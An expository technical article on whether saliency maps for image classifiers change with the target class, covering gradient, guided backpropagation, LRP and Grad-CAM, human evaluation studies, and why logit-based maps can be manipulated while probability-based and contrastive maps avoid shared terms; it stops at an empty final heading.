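# Class sensitivity of saliency maps: testing whether a visualization reflects the evidence behind an image classifier's decision

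## What a saliency map is and what it means for it to depend on the class

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of numbers that scores how important each pixel or region of a picture is to an image classifier's output. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the picture. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for it, including sensitivity map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance. Engineers use these maps to look for the cause of a wrong classification, or to check whether a network recognises an object by the object itself or by what usually appears next to it.

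A classifier computes a score for each class it knows, and a saliency map is meant to explain one of those scores. The class whose score is being explained is called the target class. It is usually the class the network predicted, but one can also request a map for "boxer" on a picture that the network labelled "tiger cat". Class sensitivity is how much the map changes when the target class changes but the picture and the network stay the same.

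### From a photograph to class scores

A photograph of a dog and a cat has become the standard illustration. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses one in which the network can detect both a "boxer" and a "tiger cat". *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the sizes of a typical network of that period, trained on 1.3 million pictures from 1,000 classes. The photograph would pass through this network as follows.

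The network receives 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. In the first convolutional layer, 96 learned filters slide across the picture, and each computes a weighted sum of the 7 × 7 pixels beneath it at every position. The result is 96 feature maps, grids of numbers that record where each filter's pattern occurs. A ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grids to 55 × 55. Four more convolutional layers each process the previous layer's output in much the same way. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire objects in the fifth.

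At that point the photograph has become 256 grids of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers below it, turn these into 1,000 logits, one raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{d} e^{S_d}}$$

The forward pass leaves two records. The ReLU mask shows which ReLUs passed their value on and which set it to zero. The pooling switches give the position of the maximum in each pooling region. Both depend on the photograph but not on the class for which a saliency map is later computed.

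### The gradient map and where the class enters

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier simple enough to need no explanation. If the score is linear in the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, then the size of the weight on a pixel measures how much that pixel matters for class $c$. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of a given picture $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. Their map takes the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel $(i,j)$ and, since a pixel has three colour channels $k$, keeps the largest of the three:

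$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right| \text{ at } I = I_0$$

A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues printed maps only for the class with the highest score, but for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest they derived an object's bounding box from the map of each of the top five predicted classes. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method was not limited to image labels in training. Using the maps this way makes sense only if the map for each class highlights that class's own object.

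A raw gradient map looks like a scatter of bright specks. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes these maps as visually noisy and at best roughly aligned with the regions a person would pick out.

Backpropagation computes the derivative from the top of the network down. It begins with a vector that has a 1 at the target class and a 0 at the other 999 places, a one-hot vector $e_c$, and sends it through the layers in reverse. Let $W_l$ stand for the weights of layer $l$ (a convolution is also a multiplication by a matrix) and $D_l$ for the ReLU mask and pooling switches of that layer. In a network of $L$ such layers the derivative is

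$$\nabla S_c = W_1^\top D_1^\top \, W_2^\top D_2^\top \cdots W_{L-1}^\top D_{L-1}^\top \, W_L^\top e_c$$

The class appears only in $e_c$, at the far right, which selects one row of the last weight matrix. In the network of Simonyan and colleagues, that row is a list of 4,096 numbers. Everything to the left of it is the same for "tiger cat" and "boxer", whereas the photograph affects every $D_l$. Whether the two maps look different therefore depends on how much of the difference between the two rows remains after both are multiplied by the same matrices.

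For the true gradient, the formula is linear in $e_c$, so subtracting the boxer gradient from the cat gradient gives the gradient of $S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{boxer}}$. The two gradients can therefore be equal only if no tiny change to any pixel would alter the gap between the scores. This guarantee applies to the signed derivatives but not to the finished map. For example, if a network has two classes and $S_2 = -S_1$, the gradients are opposite at every pixel, and taking absolute values makes the two maps identical.

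### Five other ways down

Other methods change the signal that travels back through the network, or stop it before it reaches the input. All of them still start with a vector whose only nonzero entry is at the target class.

**Gradient times input** multiplies the derivative by the value of the pixel:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, and reports that the resulting pictures are much better. The map's values can be positive or negative, and they depend on the photograph's pixel values as well as the gradient, so a pixel whose stored value is zero receives zero whatever its gradient.

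**DeconvNet** and **guided backpropagation** differ from the gradient only at the ReLUs. Let $x_l$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the way up and $R_{l+1}$ the signal that reaches it on the way down; the bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation then follow, in this order:

$$R_l = R_{l+1}\,\mathbf{1}[x_l > 0]$$

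$$R_l = R_{l+1}\,\mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0]$$

$$R_l = R_{l+1}\,\mathbf{1}[x_l > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0]$$

Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the difference in terms of where the mask comes from. The gradient takes it from below, from the activations that the picture caused. DeconvNet takes it from above, from the sign of the returning signal, and guided backpropagation applies both. Four ReLU units with invented numbers show the effect:

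| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering on the way up | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Signal arriving on the way down | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Passed on by the gradient | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by DeconvNet | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus built DeconvNet to show which pattern in a picture activated a chosen unit. It produces a map for a class when it starts from that class's logit. Its output resembles a small piece of the original photograph. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* because DeconvNet gave poor reconstructions in their network, which had no pooling layers and hence no switches. Their pictures are the sharpest of the group, with clean outlines and details such as eyes and stripes. They also state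 that neither method computes a true gradient. Both methods modify backpropagation, and the guarantee about differences between classes does not extend to them.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) sends down shares of the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the classifier's output itself as the "relevance" of the top unit. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance among the units $i$ below it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum:

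$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from $i$ to $k$. A unit that supplied 30% of the sum receives 30% of the relevance, and one whose contribution had the opposite sign to the sum receives relevance of the opposite sign. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation requirement, which many rules satisfy. The formula above is the basic rule, and a common version adds a small constant ε to keep the denominator away from zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to images of tissue, with heatmaps that show pixels in favour of the class in red and pixels against it in blue. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive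 Feature Attribution*, show that LRP reduces to gradient times input when the network uses ReLU without bias terms and every layer uses the ε version of the rule.

**Grad-CAM** stops at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues average the derivative of the class score over all $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, which gives one weight per feature map, and add up the maps with these weights:

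$$M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. In the VGG network, a common test case, the resulting map has only 14 × 14 cells, so enlarging it to the size of the photograph produces a soft blob of colour with no detail inside.

### Class sensitivity, sensitivity to the weights and faithfulness

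Measuring class sensitivity requires a way to compare two maps. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) averages the Euclidean distance between the maps for two labels. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compute a rank correlation, which is near 1 when both maps rank the pixels similarly.

Researchers in this area also test whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. *Robust Explainability* (2021) lists insensitivity to the class and insensitivity to the weights as separate limitations, and it is easy to construct a map that has only one of them. For example, a map made by averaging all the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and enlarging the result would change completely with new weights, but it is the same for "boxer" and "tiger cat" because its computation doesn't use the class. The textbook chapter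 considers this average and rejects it because feature maps hold information about all classes together.

Faithfulness is agreement between what a map marks as important and what changes the network's output. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measure it by starting from a blank or blurred image, restoring the original pixels in the order of their importance on the map, and recording how quickly the output for the class rises. A map can be perfectly class-sensitive and still score badly on this test. For example, a program that paints the top half of every picture for "tiger cat" and the bottom half for "boxer" produces maps that change with the class but contain no information about the network. Li and colleagues treat faithfulness and sensitivity as different dimensions of quality, and none of the methods they compared was best on all their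 metrics.

A method whose maps are meant to explain "why this class" needs class sensitivity, though class sensitivity is far from sufficient. If a network's cat score depends only on the left half of a photograph and its boxer score only on the right half, a correct cat map is blank on the right and a correct boxer map is blank on the left. A method that returns the same map for both classes must be wrong about at least one of them. Zeiler and Fergus found something close to this in a real network when they slid a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. The network predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but its prediction changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. The evidence for the two classes was in different places, so a single map could not have located both correctly.

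### When two maps should overlap

The argument applies to a method's maps across many pictures and pairs of classes. Any one pair of maps can correctly be similar, because the two class scores may depend on the same pixels.

Dog breeds are the obvious case. Suppose a network scores two breeds from three features, fur ($f$), a boxer's muzzle ($b$) and a mastiff's wrinkles ($m$):

$$S_{\text{boxer}} = 3f + 2b, \qquad S_{\text{mastiff}} = 3f + 2m$$

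A faithful map for either breed marks the fur more strongly than anything else. But the fur cancels out of the difference between the two scores, which is $2b - 2m$. Both maps correctly show what raises each score, but most of what they show does not explain why the network preferred one breed to the other. Explaining that preference requires a contrastive map, which shows what favours one class over another.

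Even the maps for a cat and a dog are likely to overlap somewhat, because all of a network's classes share its layers. Rebuffi and colleagues found that learned features distinguish less between classes the closer they lie to the input, and they show feature maps that respond to dogs and cats alike. The backward pass can produce overlap that looks the same, because the masks and switches of one photograph can create the same outlines on every map. We therefore cannot tell from a single pair of similar maps which of the two sources caused the overlap.

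The choice of classes can help show whether shared evidence explains the similarity between two maps. Rebuffi and colleagues compare the map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring one. For a picture of a fence, the lowest-scoring class was "black widow spider". The picture contains no spider, so the map for that class should be uninformative. If it resembles the map for the top class, shared evidence is unlikely to explain why. *CASE* (2025) instead compares the two highest-scoring classes and counts high agreement among the top 5% of pixels as a violation of class specificity. This is closer to the question a user would ask, since the runner-up is the label the network nearly gave. It is also harder to interpret, because if both classes are dog breeds, much of the agreement may be correct.

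## Why a convincing picture is no evidence about the decision

Most people check a saliency map by eye. They compute one map, for the class the network predicted, and judge whether the coloured region would be good evidence for that class. If the network predicted "boxer" and the map outlines a dog, the map looks right. This check cannot detect class insensitivity, because that requires a second map for another class. Someone who is satisfied with the first map has no reason to compute another.

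### One object, one map

Benchmark pictures add to the problem because most contain a single object. A method might outline whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the class requested. On a photograph of a boxer alone, its map for "boxer" would cover the dog, roughly as a correct map would. On the photograph of the dog and the cat, it would cover both animals in both maps, and anyone who compared the maps would notice the mistake. A single map of a single object doesn't allow that comparison. *CASE* reports that on single-label pictures, Grad-CAM's maps for the two highest-scoring classes marked nearly the same regions, although either map would have looked plausible alone.

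*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one labelled as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other as evidence for a transverse flute. The heatmaps look essentially the same. Shared evidence is an unlikely reason, since dogs and flutes have little in common. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably accept it, and Rudin objects to printing maps only for the correct class. If a method returns the same map for every class, the map for the correct class will look reasonable even when the network is always wrong.

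Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models whose reasoning people can follow directly, with no separate explanation. The example alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it covers only one photograph and one kind of map (an attention map). It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

### The edge detector

An edge detector marks the places where a picture changes sharply. It needs no training and has no classes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output for three photographs with the maps that common saliency methods produced for an ImageNet classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Guided backpropagation and its variants came closest by a numerical measure of structural similarity. Adebayo and colleagues also erased everything but the edges from a photograph and computed the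 maps again. The maps from guided backpropagation looked much the same as before, and so did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to combine fine detail with a rough location.

A very small network shows where such outlines can come from. It slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey picture $x$, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get its only output, $l$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

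$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The formula depends on the photograph only through the nine values of $a$ around the pixel. In an even patch of sky, all nine are equal and don't change from one pixel to the next, so the gradient is constant. At the border between sky and dog, some of them switch and the gradient changes. The map therefore shows the outline of the dog even if the filter is random and the network has no classes to tell apart. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

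A map that looks like an edge drawing can still be correct, because the network may depend on edges. But the comparison shows that a viewer can't tell by eye whether a map reflects that dependence or only traces the edges in the image. To separate the two cases, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, and found that guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. They also warn of confirmation bias. The edges of a bird are on the bird, so someone who knows that the network predicted a bird will easily read them as the reason for the prediction.

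### Which map do people prefer?

Some researchers have tried to make visual inspection more objective by asking many people instead of one, but the result depends on the question they ask. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a variant of Grad-CAM, reports a vote among 13 people with no background in the field. For each of 250 pictures, they knew the class, saw one map from each method, and chose the map that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, with the two judged about equal on the remaining third. The paper presents this as greater trust in the network. But both maps explained the same network, so its reliability was the same in both cases. A method that drew a neat outline of the object, whichever class it was explaining, could have won the same vote.

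Studies from 2026 still ask people to judge saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand the decision and whether the maps inspired trust in it. Participants in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) marked the regions of an artwork that they considered important for a class, then ranked seven heatmaps by how well they matched those regions. The rankings measure agreement between the map and a person, but the network may have used something else.

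*MorphoSHAP* (2026) adds a task with a correct answer. Participants saw a heatmap next to a picture showing only the highlighted part, and had to name the object from a list. They saw the full picture only afterwards, when they chose the clearest map. The naming task is stricter than a vote, but a person can recognise a dog from any map that leaves enough of the dog visible, regardless of what the network based its decision on.

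People also cannot see from a heatmap which alternative class the highlighted region helps to rule out. In an example from *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), highlighted fur helps to explain why a dog is a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but not why it is a dog rather than a cat.

### Can people tell which class a map explains?

A more useful experiment hides the target class and asks viewers to identify it. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for Grad-CAM with 43 online workers. They chose photographs containing exactly two labelled categories and computed a map for each category. Workers then said which of the two categories the map depicted, so guessing would be right half the time. Each of the 90 picture-category pairs received nine ratings for each method.

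Viewers identified the class in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with DeconvNet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that guided backpropagation looks better than DeconvNet, even though it was less informative about the class.

In a second experiment in the same paper, this one on trust, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on pictures that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 received an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. So people could pick out the better network from guided backpropagation maps, even though they could not tell from them which class was the target. The maps contained some information about which network had produced them, perhaps because the two have different architectures.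 But a high trust score did not require a map that depended on the class.

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, ran a larger version of the hidden-class experiment. They studied vision-language models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text, so one can request a map for any word. In their example, the map for "sheep" also lights up on a photograph of a horse and a dog. They used five methods to compute maps for 50 photographs, each with at least two objects. They made each map twice, once in the ordinary way and once after removing from the requested word's representation what it shared with related words. The 200 participants, who did not know the word, judged whether the map focused on the first object, the second or neither.

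Removing the shared part made the answers more accurate, and the effect was large compared with the variation among answers ($F(1,1950) = 149.8$, $p < 0.001$). Since the photographs and networks stayed the same, overlap between the classes must have caused some of the participants' mistakes. Their confidence and trust also rose. Trust could reflect accuracy in this experiment because participants, unlike someone using a saliency map to check a prediction, learned the right answer before they rated how well the map had worked.

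### Believing the wrong prediction

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, using photographs of bird species and images from ImageNet. In one task, participants saw a photograph, a prediction with the class name removed, and a saliency map for that prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

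These figures do not measure how much belief the maps added, because Kim and colleagues had no group without maps. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) makes that comparison for AI explanations. Participants' accuracy was 37.0% when they answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose significantly at the last step.

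In the other main task of *HIVE*, participants saw maps for four candidate classes side by side and chose the correct class. Inspecting a single map leaves out a comparison close to this one. With Grad-CAM, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had made a mistake, and guessing would give 25%. The maps therefore barely helped participants find the right class when the network was wrong, which is when a user would need them. Participants still valued explanations enough that, on average across the studies, they would switch to a network without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones.

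*HIVE* also tests BagNet, a network whose maps are correct by construction. BagNet computes a heatmap for each class and adds up its values to get that class's score, so the predicted class is the one whose map has the highest total. To find the prediction among four bird classes, participants only had to pick the most strongly coloured map. They succeeded in 50.4% of cases when the prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues infer that the maps for the leading classes look alike to people, although the differences between them determine the prediction. People who judge maps by eye can therefore miss a difference that matters, as well as accept a map that ignores the class.

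### Can people predict what the network will do?

A person who has understood a network from its maps should be able to predict its output on new pictures. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people with a technical background. For each of 14 new photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in the new photograph. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. The study used LRP partly because most people in its pilot studies preferred maps that follow the contours of objects.

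The group with maps was right 60.7% of the time and the group without them 55.1%, a difference that was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). The maps had a much greater effect on what people believed about the network. Participants listed the features they thought it was sensitive to. In the group with maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% in the group without. This group mentioned general properties such as colour and background less often, although these can also influence a network. Both groups had trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% for objects the network detected correctly, 46.9% for false detections and 36.7% for objects it missed.

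In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues obtained better results for saliency maps in one of three tasks. Their 1,150 participants studied a network's predictions, with or without maps, and then all predicted its output on new pictures without maps. One control group studied maps that mark the eye-catching parts of a picture and don't depend on the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the last of three sessions.

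| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | ImageNet, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps that ignore the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient map | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Each group had about 30 people, so differences of a few points mean little. Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on huskies and wolves is too large to dismiss, and the control maps brought no gain there, so Grad-CAM helped because its maps carried information about the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which fits the ImageNet column but not the leaf column.

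The husky task was easy to solve with a map because the network ignored the animal and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, which a patch of colour next to the animal reveals at once. For the leaf task, Colin and colleagues picked two families that people can't separate by shape, so participants had to notice veins and leaf margins, and the maps helped less. On ImageNet, where the task was to understand the network's errors, no method clearly helped. Colin and colleagues found that measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would be useful. The difficulty of seeing which feature a map pointed to was a better predictor.

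Selvaraju and colleagues also used maps to correct a network. They trained it to distinguish doctors from nurses on 250 pictures of each from an image search. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles, and the researchers found that 78% of the pictured doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

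In both successful cases, the network relied on the wrong part of the picture, and people only needed to know which part. A map that marked the snow for both "husky" and "wolf" would have exposed the first bias just as well, so these successes are no evidence that the maps were class-sensitive. Selvaraju and colleagues also had evidence besides the maps, since they could count the pictures and retrain the network to see whether it improved.

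## Choosing what to explain: a class score, a probability or a difference between classes

All the methods introduced so far can explain a class's logit (its raw score), its probability, or the difference between two classes' logits. Many users never make this choice, because their software has a default. Wang and Wang observe in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) that image classifiers in the PyTorch library usually end at the logits, so popular explanation packages compute maps of the logit even for methods designed to explain the probability. Lerma and Lucas report in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) that some implementations of Grad-CAM use the probability, although its inventors used the logit. The choice matters because part of a logit may have no influence on the prediction, and that part can make the maps for two classes look alike.

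### A term that all the logits share

Suppose someone adds the same number $t$ to every logit of a network. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+t}}{\sum_d e^{S_d+t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{S_c}}{e^t \sum_d e^{S_d}} = P_c$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, a property known as shift-invariance. The number can differ from one image to the next, so Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, replace it with an arbitrary function $g$ of the image. Every logit becomes $S_c + g$, and every gradient becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. The choice of $g$ can give the gradient map almost any pattern without changing the probabilities or the training loss. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

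A picture with three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, is enough to show the problem. Let a network score two classes as follows:

$$S_{\text{cat}} = 2a + 3c, \qquad S_{\text{dog}} = 2b + 3c$$

The gradient map is $(2, 0, 3)$ for "cat" and $(0, 2, 3)$ for "dog", so pixel $c$ has the largest value in both. But $3c$ cancels out of the softmax, and the probability of "cat" is

$$P_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2a - 2b)}}$$

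Pixel $c$ has no effect on it. The cosine similarity of the two maps is $9/13 \approx 0.69$. It would be 1 if the maps had the same proportions and 0 if they had no nonzero pixels in common.

Raising the coefficient of $c$ from 3 to 13 in both logits changes the maps to $(2, 0, 13)$ and $(0, 2, 13)$. Their similarity rises to $169/173 = 0.98$, although the network still gives the same probabilities for every picture. Dropping $c$ from both logits would lower the similarity to 0. Subtracting $a + b$ from both as well would make the maps opposites, $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, 0)$. Networks with identical predictions can therefore produce logit maps whose similarity lies anywhere from −1 to just below 1.

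The difference $S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{dog}}$ has the gradient $(2, -2, 0)$ in every version. It shows that pixel $a$ favours "cat", pixel $b$ favours "dog" and pixel $c$ is irrelevant to the choice between them. In a test of class sensitivity, two logit maps may look alike because the method ignores the class, because both classes rely on the same evidence, or because the logits share a term that does not affect the choice between the classes.

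### Changing a map without changing a prediction

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all channels at the upper left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Each logit then rose steeply with the activity in that corner, but the added amount was the same for all classes, so no probability changed.

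On a photograph with a soccer ball, Grad-CAM computed from the altered logits marked the upper left corner instead of the ball. It marked the same corner when Lerma and Lucas asked for a map for "maze", although the original network's map for that class followed the white lines on the grass. The same happened with a picture of a dog. Grad-CAM maps computed from the probabilities were the same before and after the alteration. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a public repository of networks could plant such a term, and that users would hardly notice because the outputs stay the same.

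Changing the final layer's weights can change a saliency map without changing the predicted probabilities. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows this for CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM adds up the last feature maps using the final layer's weights for the target class. Adding $\delta$ to the weight of feature map $A^k$ for every class changes each class's map from $M$ to $M + \delta A^k$, but the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting a large enough $\delta$ makes positive weights negative, and a ReLU then erases regions that the map highlighted before. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) raises the same objection to HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and replaces its maps with contrasts between classes.

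The effect can be large. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, built two final layers that give the same predictions for every picture. They placed pictures of different classes in a grid and computed LRP maps for "bighorn". The picture of the bighorn received 65.7% of the positive relevance with one final layer and 11.9% with the other.

### Do ordinary networks have this problem?

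These alterations were all deliberate, but Lerma and Lucas think a similar term could also arise unintentionally, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities and so cannot penalise it. Cross-entropy doesn't create such a term in the final layer either, because its derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the average of the final layer's weights over the classes therefore stays at its initial value, or shrinks if training includes the usual penalty on large weights. A trained network is thus unlikely to have a term in its final layer that is as large as the planted one and common to all 1,000 classes. Two or three similar classes can still share a large term, such as one that responds to the fur of two dog breeds.

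There is also a shared part in every logit that no one has to plant. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

$$S_c = \log P_c + \log \sum_d e^{S_d}$$

The last term is the same for all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret $e^{S_c}$ as proportional to the joint probability density of the image and class $c$. Summing over classes then gives the density of the image itself, up to the same constant, so the last term measures how typical the image is, regardless of class. On this interpretation, a logit map partly shows which pixels make the image resemble those the network learned from. That could explain why logit maps look sensible even though training does not force them to.

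To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that moved this hidden density closer to the real distribution of pictures or further away from it. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest with the average colour and measured the accuracy. Networks with the improved density produced maps that better identified unimportant pixels, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 78.01% to 72.20%.

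In a second experiment, which is more troubling for logit maps, Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps of all these networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The maps from the networks with the improved density worked better than the ordinary network's own. A map can therefore do well on this test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain, perhaps because it marks what is generally informative in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain decisions, and recommend testing faithfulness by measuring the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit has the same ambiguity as its gradient.

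### What a map of the probability contains

The chain rule shows how the gradient of a probability is related to the gradients of the logits. Raising the target's own logit $S_t$ changes its probability $P_t$ at the rate $P_t(1 - P_t)$. Raising the logit of another class $s$ changes it at the rate $-P_t P_s$. Multiplying each rate by the gradient of the corresponding logit and adding up gives

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\,\nabla S_t - P_t \sum_{s \neq t} P_s \nabla S_s$$

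Taking out the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ leaves

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big[\nabla S_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_t} = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{S_k}}$$

Wang and Wang call the expression in square brackets the weighted contrast. It is the target's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients. The weights $\alpha_s$ are a softmax over all classes except the target. Since they sum to one, any term common to all the logits cancels in the subtraction. The factor in front of the brackets is a single positive number for the whole image, so it has no effect on a heatmap that software rescales for display.

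Mean contrast and max contrast are simpler than the weighted contrast. Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of the other classes' maps, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the strongest other class. Suppose the three-pixel network has a third class, "car", with a constant logit, and the probabilities are 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "car". The weighted contrast for "cat" then gives the "dog" map a weight of 0.75 and the "car" map a weight of 0.25.

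| Map for "cat" | Pixel $a$ | Pixel $b$ | Pixel $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean contrast | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Max contrast | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Weighted contrast | 2 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

Pixel $c$ matters again because it raises the scores of both animals but not of the car, which helps to explain why the network did not choose "car". The weighted contrast gives the pixel a modest value because "car" had a low probability.

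In a network that classifies 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that mean contrast produced nearly the same map as ordinary Grad-CAM. With max contrast, the maps for the two top-scoring species were exact negatives of each other and contained nothing about the third-ranked species. Those two maps would show the greatest possible difference on a class-sensitivity test, but the subtraction guarantees that result for any network.

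Computing a weighted contrast does not require a separate map for every class. For the gradient, gradient times input and Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, a single backward pass from the probability gives the same result up to the positive factor, because these methods are linear in the signal sent back from the output. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are not linear in it, since their masks depend on its sign, and a contrastive version of such a method needs other changes to its backward rules.

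In the photograph of the dog and the cat, evidence for "boxer" lowers the probability of "tiger cat", so if the classifier also gives "boxer" a substantial probability, the subtraction tends to make the dog's region negative in the map for "tiger cat".

### The bird experiments and their reproduction

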